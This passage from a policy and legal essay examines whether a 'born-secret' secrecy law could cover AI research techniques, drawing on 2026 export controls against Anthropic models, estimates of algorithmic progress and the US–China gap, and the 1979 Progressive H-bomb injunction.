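Ten days later the Commerce Department used a statute that did give it compulsory powers. Anthropic had launched two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable's safeguards and was meant for a smaller group of institutions doing cybersecurity work (Fortune, 2026). On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either version.

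Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had regularly sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one so broad. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a regulation on exports that foreign military intelligence might use, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* on the trade site Cyber Security News.

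The letter applied inside the United States as well as abroad. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access to the models. The company could not reliably separate American customers from foreign ones at that scale, so it withdrew both models from everyone that day.

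The government did not publish its reasons. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process for doing so. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

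Commerce lifted the controls in stages after they had lasted 18 days in all. On June 26 it let selected partners and their foreign employees use the models. In a June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for exports or deemed exports of either model. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable by July 1, after agreeing to new safeguards against jailbreaks.

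### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI held back its next model without receiving a directive. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to only around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that the government had requested the limited release and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". After further government testing, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the model to the public two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

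The official was right about the June 2 order, but companies had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor. In July, Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter to Anthropic, according to S&P Global (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly completed it in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when Adam Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* for the legal site Lawfare.

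### Could an export letter stop the paper?

The June directive controlled access to two named models but did not restrict research findings. Its reported wording would have let Anthropic's researchers publish how they trained Fable while nobody was allowed to use it. The directive also did not cover the company's next model. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without any export controls. The institute wants companies to disclose such models to the government, but disclosure would not restrict what they publish about their methods.

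Commerce could try writing a letter about the laboratory's method instead. Export law covers technical know-how as well as products, so the letter could require a licence before the laboratory explained the unpublished method to a foreigner, including one on its own staff. The institute estimates that foreign nationals make up more than half of the researchers at the top AI companies. Such a letter could therefore immediately divide a research team into people who can be told about the method freely and people who can be told only under a licence.

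Publication is harder for Commerce to prevent. The export regulations generally exclude technology that is already public and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish and share freely. The laboratory would argue that its paper falls under the second exception. Commerce could reply that a company's commercial know-how is not fundamental research, but using a trade law to forbid an American from publishing at home would bring an immediate First Amendment challenge. Even where the law is clear, controls on know-how are hard to enforce. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than those on physical goods.

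In practice, the government might be able to get a paper delayed with a phone call. A laboratory that also sold models might agree in order to avoid a letter like Anthropic's, and no court would ever rule on whether officials could have blocked the paper. A university group or non-profit with no product to withdraw would have much less to lose by refusing. A born-secret statute would therefore add most to the government's power over researchers who sell nothing, want no patent and intend to publish, because officials now have the least leverage over them.

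## Which AI techniques a statute would cover, and whether they would stay secret

To cover researchers whom existing law does not, a born-secret statute would have to specify which results they may not publish. Congress did this for nuclear weapons by naming three subjects. That approach fits AI less well, because AI techniques differ from bomb designs in what people use them for, who understands them and how easily they spread.

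### AI techniques compared with bomb design

A bomb design has almost no peaceful use, while a technique that makes language models cheaper to train helps a hospital's transcription service as much as a hacking tool. Supporters of secrecy can answer that reactor physics also had both civilian and military uses, and that it stayed inside Restricted Data until officials released it piece by piece. But Congress imposed that secrecy in 1946, when there was no private nuclear power industry to disrupt, whereas AI companies already sell products built on the techniques in question.

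Far more people outside government understand AI than understood bomb design in 1946. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. That is few enough to vet, since millions of Americans hold security clearances. It would be harder to control what these researchers share, because they work for competing companies and universities in many countries, whereas the wartime physicists worked for the government. They also learned the field from open papers, which a new law could not make secret again.

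Scarce materials limit misuse in both fields, though not equally. In 1976 the Princeton student John Phillips could sketch a crude bomb but could not have built one, because he had no plutonium. Computer chips similarly limit the misuse of AI. Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty around chips because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones from a concentrated supply chain.

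Discovering a technique takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model with it. Scher cites research by Peter Barnett, which found that developers produced about half of the innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Finding out which ideas matter takes more computing power, because many that do well in small experiments fail in large ones.

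New techniques also reduce the number of chips a given model requires by about two-thirds every year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate. Better techniques therefore weaken chip controls, as Scher and colleagues argue in defence of their treaty. This is one of the best arguments that supporters of secrecy have.

AI techniques can also be very compact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to protect. Some techniques fill tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes them hard to steal, while others fit into a few sentences. Participants in the study said that the central idea of the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

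Some nuclear ideas are compact too, but they stay dangerous for much longer than most AI techniques, which lose their value as better ones replace them. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, so keeping the design secret is useful for decades.

Finally, a technique for training models more cheaply harms nobody by itself. Gibbons argues that even a released model does its harm through the people who misuse it, and a training technique is one step further removed. Supporters of secrecy can point to exceptions, such as methods for improving a model after its main training. These often cost little, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that they could let small teams strengthen models that anyone can download. A government can classify a bomb design without first settling whether its spread would do more good than harm. For general improvements to AI, Brass-Gershovich and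 colleagues call that question "highly contested" and decline to judge it.

### Testing two definitions

A drafter could define the secret techniques by what they do or by naming them. A definition by function might cover any technique that "improves the capability or efficiency of frontier AI". A definition by list might name four fields:

1. neural-network designs;
2. methods for training language models on large bodies of text;
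3. reinforcement learning for language models, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task;
4. chip-level code written for AI.

The table applies both definitions to five cases.

| Case | Definition by function | Definition by list |
|---|---|---|
| The published transformer design | Covers it, wrongly | Covers it, wrongly |
| A new reinforcement-learning recipe | Covers it if it works on frontier models | Covers it, but misses a substitute that avoids reinforcement learning |
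| A chip-level code optimisation | Covers it, together with much routine engineering | Covers it, but misses the same gain from a general-purpose compiler |
| An interpretability method, for seeing how a model works inside | Covers it if it helps anyone to improve a model | Leaves it out, even if it exposes a valuable training method |
| A faster Fourier transform | Covers it if frontier AI turns out to benefit | Leaves it out |

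**The transformer.** Google researchers published this design in 2017, so no law can make it secret now. Both definitions still cover it because neither exempts published work, and nor does the Atomic Energy Act. An exemption for anything already public would solve this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude public knowledge from their own definition, unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary product.

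An exemption would not have helped in 2017, when the transformer was new. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a modest standard of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The paper extrapolates a gap of about 77 times at the scale of 2017's notable models. The transformer's inventors therefore could not have measured its full importance with small experiments. Under the function definition, they would have held a state secret before anyone could tell that it was one. A list drawn up in 2016 might have named improvements to LSTMs and missed the transformer, while a list that named all neural-network designs would have covered much student coursework.

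Supporters of a statute most want it to cover the reinforcement-learning recipe, and both definitions do. The function definition leaves unclear when the recipe becomes covered. If a recipe works on a small model in March and on a frontier model in September, it is hard to say whether researchers who presented it at a conference in June broke the law. The list is clearer but easier to avoid. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains a model on people's preferences without a reinforcement-learning loop, so a list that named only reinforcement learning would have missed it.

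**The chip-level code.** FlashAttention, published in 2022, rearranges the transformer's calculations so that the chip reads and writes less memory. It made long passages of text faster to process without changing what the model computes. The function definition covers a similar optimisation because it would make frontier AI more efficient, even though it would also speed up a small model that reads medical scans. Engineers do this work every day, so an agency would have to treat much of their output as potentially secret. The list covers code written for AI, but not a better general-purpose compiler (the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip) that produces the same gain.

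**The interpretability method.** Researchers develop interpretability methods largely to find out whether a model is safe. A method that shows why a model fails also shows its developers what to fix, so the function definition could make safety research secret. It could also have covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop as a way of making AI follow people's wishes. That technique became a standard way to make language models more useful, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of one that would have given a thief an advantage in every later model. A statute meant to prevent dangerous AI would defeat its purpose if it stopped researchers from sharing such work. The list avoids this by leaving interpretability out, although a company could then publish a training method by calling it interpretability.

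**The Fourier transform**, used in phones, radar and medical scanners, splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026), OpenAI proved in November 2026 that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough in the standard mathematical model of such calculations, and that no method can do better. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. For a million numbers, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the formulas suggest four or five times fewer operations. But they ignore constant factors, which could cancel that reduction in practice.

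Some AI designs use Fourier transforms to process long sequences, so the result might one day make frontier AI more efficient. Under the function definition, its legal status would depend on engineering that nobody has done yet. The list leaves it out, which is better, because a statute that covered it would also cover much of the mathematics of computation.

The function definition would also cover prompting methods, such as adding "let's think step by step" to a question, which improved some models' answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include these methods among their examples of techniques. A statute using this definition would have made that instruction secret from creation in 2022, even though any chatbot user could have discovered it by accident.

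A numerical threshold would remove trivial cases like this one. For example, the statute could cover only techniques that cut the computing needed for a given result by at least a factor of ten. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer falls below that threshold at the lower standard of performance and above it at the higher one. A threshold of two would not be much better, since most of the individual improvements they tested fell below it. An agency also can't simply multiply small gains together, because the improvements they tested should have produced a combined gain of 21.7 times but produced only 7.9. A workable threshold would have to specify a scale, a standard of performance and an older design for comparison, and officials would have to revise all three regularly.

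The list is the better starting point because a researcher can check it before publishing. But it covers only what its drafters thought of, and a born-secret rule is meant to control discoveries that officials have not yet seen. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would let an international body update the definitions of restricted research. Each update would still come after the discovery, so the secrecy of the newest techniques would depend on an official's decision, much as with ordinary classified information. The function definition avoids that delay, but many researchers could not tell whether it applied to them, and such uncertainty is a legal defect called vagueness.

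### How techniques leak

A clear definition does not keep a technique secret once people know it. To study how adversaries might obtain techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI and security, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Their report lists 44 methods of attack, most of which also apply to stealing model weights. Six are specific to techniques, mainly because people can pass a technique on in words:

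- drawing information out of employees in conversation;
- learning from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- watching or listening from inside it;
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen;
- corrupting training data so that a model gives techniques away.

The workshop participants consistently ranked spying through people as the most serious threat. Even loyal employees can reveal something by accident in casual conversations, in conference talks or at social events, and the report concludes that technical controls alone cannot prevent this.

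The specialists judged several of the other methods feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, including the use of exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. A company's own AI coding assistant might also show one team's secrets to another if it can read all of the company's code. These are expert judgements about what could happen, not evidence of how often techniques leak in practice.

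Selling a product can also expose the technique behind it. Outsiders can partly infer a model's design from its answers, speed and published test results, and anyone who obtains the weights may learn more. Some training methods leave no visible trace, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that rivals can easily notice and copy. A born-secret law would not hide such an idea unless it also stopped companies from selling the models.

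A statute would help most against deliberate disclosure. An engineer who steals a trade secret, such as a training recipe, for a foreign competitor can already go to prison under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A criminal statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act could add longer sentences and would also cover a recipe that its owner had chosen to share. It would do little about careless remarks, because the offences in the nuclear law require at least a reason to believe that the information is secret or that someone will misuse it. A researcher who does not realise that she has given away a useful hint would have no reason to believe either.

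A stolen technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled leading American models on several tests. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Small groups would struggle to use most leaked techniques, although they could sell them to someone with the resources to do so.

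### How much delay secrecy buys

The delay depends on how much a technique is worth and how long it stays secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A technique that halves it is therefore worth eight months of average progress. More generally, a technique that cuts the computing by a factor of *k* is worth 8 × log₂ *k* months:

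- a factor of 1.5 is worth just under five months;
- a factor of two is worth eight months;
- a factor of eight is worth 24 months, because two years contain three halvings.

If a rival made no progress for two years while the leader progressed at the average rate, the rival would need eight times as much computing to match the leader's results.

The eight-month figure is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares four estimates of efficiency progress and combines them, giving half the weight to the one based on prices. The table converts the paper's annual rates into halving times and two-year savings, with ranges in brackets.

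| Estimate | Time for computing needs to halve | Saving over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | 7 times (3–40) |
| Training image-recognition models | 9 months (4–25) | 6 times (2–64) |
| Running open-weight models, inferred from prices | 7 months (4–19) | 10 times (2–46) |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | Nearly 8 years | 1.2 times |
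| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 9 months (4–20) | 6 times (2–57) |

The combined estimate is close to the RAND figure, but its range is so wide that two years of secrecy could be worth a factor of two or a factor of more than fifty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers another check by looking for models that match an earlier model's abilities with less computing. An agency could use this method to see whether a rival had caught up.

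The slowest estimate in the table comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that a few techniques account for most of the gains. The move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together explain 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. By the eight-month rule, the transformer was worth about two years at the smaller scale they tested and more than four years at the scale of 2017. Most of the other techniques tested were worth less than eight months each. A statute would therefore achieve very little if it kept many minor techniques secret but missed one as important as the transformer.

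These figures give the longest delay that secrecy could cause. A rival without the technique can catch up through other progress, or it can obtain the technique from a leak or its own research. The delay ends when the rival does either, so it lasts at most the technique's value in months or the time the secret holds, whichever is shorter.

Suppose that a leak would take two years on average, and that each of three rival companies would take as long to discover the technique and publish it. If these four risks are independent and constant over time, the secret lasts a quarter as long on average, or six months. If it lasts exactly six months, the delay is at most six months, whether the technique is worth eight months or 24. If it lasts a year, the delay is at most eight months for the smaller technique and 12 for the larger one. The two-year averages are only illustrative, but several moderate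 risks together can end a secret quickly.

Few cases let anyone measure how long independent discovery took. One is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. Researchers at Google described it in November 2022, and a team at DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under the same parent company, published nearly the same method about nine weeks later.

Reasoning models are a better test, because the companies involved were rivals in different countries. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without publishing its training recipe. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures R1's lag behind the first proprietary model with the same score at 130 days. DeepSeek already knew from OpenAI's product that the approach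 worked, but it would have known this under a born-secret law too, if the law had let OpenAI sell the model.

Companies already hide many techniques for commercial reasons, so some of this delay exists without a statute. A new law would add delay only for techniques that somebody would otherwise have published or carried to another company. For an important technique of this kind, a reasonable central guess is half a year of added delay, and a year or more is possible if products do not reveal the technique and testing it takes many chips.

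A broad secrecy law could also change the rate of progress. The eight-month average comes from years when researchers published freely and built on one another's work. If American researchers stopped publishing, Chinese companies would lose a source of ideas and might progress more slowly. American researchers outside the largest companies would lose that source too. But Scher expects AI systems to do much of AI research within several years, which could shorten the time rivals need to rediscover a technique.

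### What Chinese models show about a US-only rule

An American statute could not bind Chinese companies, so its value depends partly on how far they trail American ones. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Raschka finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind the best public American model when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

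Government testers find longer gaps. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own test results had implied a gap of about two months, but CAISI (2026) included tests that were not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly finds open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate measures of the gap in general ability.

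Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked the gap on hacking tasks. *AISI's Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and reports that it has stayed about the same since. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro, an openly downloadable Chinese model, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had come out about five months earlier, in June. Mythos 5 was one of the two American models whose export the Commerce Department had restricted that month.

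All these figures compare public models, and American companies may have better ones that they have not released, so the true lead could be longer. But the measured gaps are much shorter than the two years that would give an eightfold advantage, even though Chinese companies have worked under American limits on the best chips. The German broadcaster DW describes China as having gone from as much as five years behind to just a few months.

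A short gap between models does not prove that Chinese researchers found the same techniques independently. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports that Moonshot denies its progress came from distillation. The company credits Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own innovations, including a new optimiser and a hybrid form of attention, the transformer's central mechanism. 佘 argues that the release of K3.1 Pro, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, supports that account. The timing is weak evidence, since Moonshot could have gathered data earlier, but the named methods are specific enough for other researchers to examine.

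A born-secret rule would not stop Chinese companies from using distillation, because they would be learning from the answers of products that the rule would leave on sale. Nor would it apply to their own research. It would help America only to the extent that those companies depend on American papers, leaks and departing employees.

Chinese companies also publish what they find. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 with reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, and replaced some of its full attention layers with sparse attention, which needs less compute. If an American graduate student later worked out the same sparse attention method on her own, her notes would be secret in the United States under the function definition, while anyone in the world could study Moonshot's version. An exemption for published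 work would have to include foreign publications and apply from the day they appeared, or American researchers would be the only people unable to discuss the technique.

Running such a model still takes powerful hardware. Even when compressed, the weights of K3.1 Pro fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. Chips therefore limit who can use a technique even after it becomes public, which favours controlling hardware over controlling knowledge.

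The best argument for a US-only rule is that a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress became very fast, or if the government needed time to prepare for a particular danger. The rule would help only if it covered the right technique and the inventors would otherwise have published it. It could not preserve a lead of several years while companies in Beijing are months behind and publish their own methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a US-China agreement would hold for only a couple of years without global enforcement, because the next closest developer would catch up by then.

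## The 1979 Progressive case

Only one American court has issued a reasoned ruling on whether the government may use the born-secret rule to stop a private citizen from publishing. In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, federal judge Robert Warren barred a small political magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The ban lasted about six months, until a newspaper published similar material and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the doctrine, and lawyers still disagree about what the case established.

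### Morland's sources

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner with an economics degree and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 The Progressive, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, hired him to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. He had no security clearance or access to classified documents.

Morland (2005), a talk published in the Cardozo Law Review, gives four reasons for telling the secret. Morland wanted to promote disarmament by showing the bomb as an ordinary industrial product. He and his editors were confident that the article would do no harm, and they expected the First Amendment to protect them from severe punishment. Once officials became involved, he also wanted a test case against the Atomic Energy Act.

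Howard Morland started with two encyclopedia articles whose drawings of the hydrogen bomb did not match. With a $500 travel allowance, he took public tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's parts. He also interviewed five prominent experts, but he recalls that each either did not know the secret or would not help. His early guesses were wrong. He solved the puzzle in November 1978, when a veteran of the Manhattan Project looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and mentioned something it left out.

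Although the drawing was public, the veteran's remark in that conversation was not, and he may have revealed something classified. The usual description of the article as a compilation of public facts is therefore incomplete, and the case is not a clean test of what an outsider can work out from a library alone.

### From a request for comments to a court order

The magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent drafts to outside reviewers. One draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had challenged his students for years to work out the secret. Rathjens urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Energy Department.

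On February 27, 1979, the department also received the article from Day himself, with a letter asking officials to check its technical accuracy. The director of classification and an assistant secretary read the article and decided that a significant part of it was Restricted Data. On March 1 the department's general counsel told the editors by telephone that publication would injure the United States and help other nations. The assistant secretary met them the next day and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could be published.

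The lawyer for the magazine replied on March 7 that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order. The government sued the next day. The local judge withdrew because he was a friend of the magazine, and the case went to Warren in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary restraining order on March 9.

Under the government's theory, the secret parts of the article had been Restricted Data since Morland wrote them. But officials could seek an injunction only because they knew about the article before it was published. If neither Day nor Rathjens had sent it to Washington, the government might have learned of it only after publication, when it could do nothing but prosecute.

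Warren relied on sworn written statements and did not let either side cross-examine the other's experts. He considered the most sensitive material in closed hearings. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances so they could attend, but Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish. The lawyers could not tell their clients what happened in those hearings.

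As a result, Morland did not learn until September exactly what the government considered secret. According to Morland, Earl Munson, one of the magazine's lawyers, guessed in a confidential brief of March 21 that the dispute was about three concepts in the article. The next day, the department's director of classification accepted that there were three but substituted a partly different list. The government thus settled on its description of the secret two weeks after it had sued, in reply to the defence.

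### How public facts could make a secret

The government conceded that some of the article's information was already public. It argued that officials could still classify such information if it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm when "drawn together, synthesized and collated."

Suppose encyclopedias and magazines have suggested 20 ideas about how a device works, and three of them are right. A reader who doesn't know which three has 1,140 possible combinations to consider. An author who picks out the right three tells that reader something new, even though all 20 ideas were already in print.

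Warren accepted much of this argument. He wrote that Morland had needed skill to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions. He cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. He also recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year.

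Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many talented scientists. But he thought it could help a "medium size nation" avoid "blind alleys" and develop the bomb sooner. The defence said the information was easy to obtain, but Warren pointed out that only five countries had the weapon about 26 years after the United States first succeeded.

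Warren also based the injunction on a finding that the article contained vital concepts that had never been public. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore to this for the government. Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore for the defence that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from a published encyclopedia entry. Both men could have been right, since an unpublished conclusion can still follow from published material. Warren did not say how easy the derivation must be before information counts as public. The case is therefore weaker authority than it first appears for classifying a compilation of already known elements.

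In *'Born Classified'* (1979), James Goodale objected to the breadth of the government's position while the case was still before Warren. Goodale, who had been the New York Times's general counsel during the Pentagon Papers case, noted that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information, leaked it or taken it from official files. It only had to show that the information fitted the Act's definition and that the publisher had the required knowledge.

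### Why Warren granted the injunction

Warren began with the rule that courts presume a prior restraint unconstitutional. To his knowledge, his order would be the first of its kind against a publication in American history. The Supreme Court had allowed a narrow exception in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), where it said a government at war could stop newspapers from printing the sailing dates of troop ships. Warren had to decide whether the article fell within that exception.

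In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren saw three differences between that case and the Progressive case. The history concerned events that were three to 20 years old. The government had given no convincing reason why publishing it would affect national security, except that it might cause some embarrassment. In the Progressive case, unlike the earlier one, Congress had passed a specific statute that applied.

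His second point understates the government's case in 1971. Justice Potter Stewart, whose test Warren later applied, accepted that publication would probably harm the national interest, but voted against the injunction because he was not persuaded that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable.

Warren called the Atomic Energy Act the "most vital difference" between this case and the Pentagon Papers case. The Act's injunction clause let the government ask a court to stop publication, a power Congress had not given it over the Pentagon Papers. Warren held that the words "communicates, transmits or discloses" included printing in a magazine, and that the Act was neither vague nor too broad as applied to this article.

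But in his formal conclusions, Warren added that the expected harm would have justified an injunction "even in the absence of statutory authorization". This makes it hard to tell how much the injunction clause mattered. A drafter can cite the case as evidence that such a clause helps, but not that it is essential.

**Scienter.** The government relied on the lesser of the Act's two communication offences, which requires only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, had sworn that he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the country. Warren nevertheless held in a single sentence that the government had met the standard, without identifying the evidence. Zhang and Henderson read him as assuming that the publisher had the required state of mind once he had found the information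 harmful.

He could have pointed to the warnings that officials gave the editors on March 1 and 2. But if a warning is enough, the government can create the required knowledge by warning a publisher before it sues. The scienter requirement would then give little protection to anyone facing an injunction, although it would still protect people whom officials had never warned.

Warren finally compared the consequences of ruling wrongly against each side. A mistake against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights and the public's right to know, but a later court could correct it. A mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the "disparity of risk" and concluded that publishing the technical passages was comparable to revealing troop movements in wartime.

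By Warren's reasoning, a judge should stop publication when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the extra chance of catastrophe that publication causes, *H* is the harm of the catastrophe and *C* is the harm of censorship. Warren treated *H* as almost unlimited and never estimated *p*, so even a minute chance would have justified stopping publication, and the same reasoning could justify suppressing a lot of ordinary physics.

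His findings about the likelihood of harm are also inconsistent. He found that the article "could" help a country move faster and "could materially reduce the time" it needed, but also that publication "will result in" direct and immediate damage. Even the government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk that other countries would obtain the weapon, or obtain it sooner.

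A defender of Warren can answer that the injunction was preliminary, and so preserved the existing position until trial. Delay would harm the magazine, but it could still publish later if it won, whereas nobody could recall a published secret. The order also covered only the technical passages, and Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. Morland thought they were essential to his message, because he wanted readers to see the bomb as a set of parts made by identifiable companies.

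Before ruling on March 26, Warren offered the parties a last chance to settle. A panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer, all with security clearances, would have tried to agree on deletions within ten days. He took the idea of a settlement from the Federation of American Scientists, which had warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might one day raise the same conflict. The parties did not reach an agreement, and he granted the injunction. He signed his formal findings on March 28.

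### The reports on the library shelves

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report from the 1950s on an open shelf in the library of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government had declassified it and a second report by mistake, and both had been available to the public for several years. On June 11 the two sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret.

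The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because the government had released the information. He refused on June 15. He relied on a 1975 appeals court decision holding that classified information enters the public domain only when an official discloses it. In his view an accidental release did not count, and librarians had removed the reports as soon as officials discovered the error. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had already copied them.

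The Act's definition of Restricted Data excludes data that the government has declassified, with no exception for data declassified by mistake. Warren decided that the reports were not in the public domain, but did not discuss whether their contents had ceased to be Restricted Data. A drafter of any similar law would need to specify whether data declassified by mistake remains restricted.

He also rejected recent articles in the Milwaukee Sentinel and the magazine Fusion as evidence that the secret was already public. He found that they mentioned relevant ideas only in speculative and general terms, whereas Morland's article was accurate, detailed and comprehensive. By this standard, information can remain secret even after the press has printed parts of it, as long as nobody in authority has confirmed which parts are right.

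### How a newspaper ended the case

On April 25, a group of scientists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's court filings had tacitly confirmed that Morland was largely correct. They argued that nobody could have established this from unclassified sources. The Energy Department classified their letter, but The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it in full on June 13.

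Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, had also obtained a copy. He had once run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first entrant whose design the department classified. On August 27 he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, describing what he had deduced from public sources and accusing several government scientists of leaks. He sent copies to newspapers.

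The department declared this letter classified too, and obtained a restraining order against The Daily Californian. The government had now gone to court against a second publisher, though Quist counts the dispute as a single lawsuit against The Progressive. The Madison Press Connection, a newspaper in The Progressive's home city, was not under a restraining order, and it published Hansen's letter on September 16.

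The government then abandoned both cases as moot because a ruling would no longer make any practical difference. The magazine had already appealed, but its lawyers had waived the right to a fast hearing, so the injunction was still in force. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit closed the appeals on October 1 with one word, "DISMISSED". The Progressive printed the article unaltered in its November issue. On September 30, 1980, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the two cases.

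Morland considered Hansen's letter cruder than his own article and full of obvious errors. If he was right, the government dropped its case over a publication that would probably have failed the test Warren had applied in June. Morland thinks officials used the letter as an excuse to withdraw. They may have feared losing on appeal, and may also have seen little point in suing one newspaper after another.

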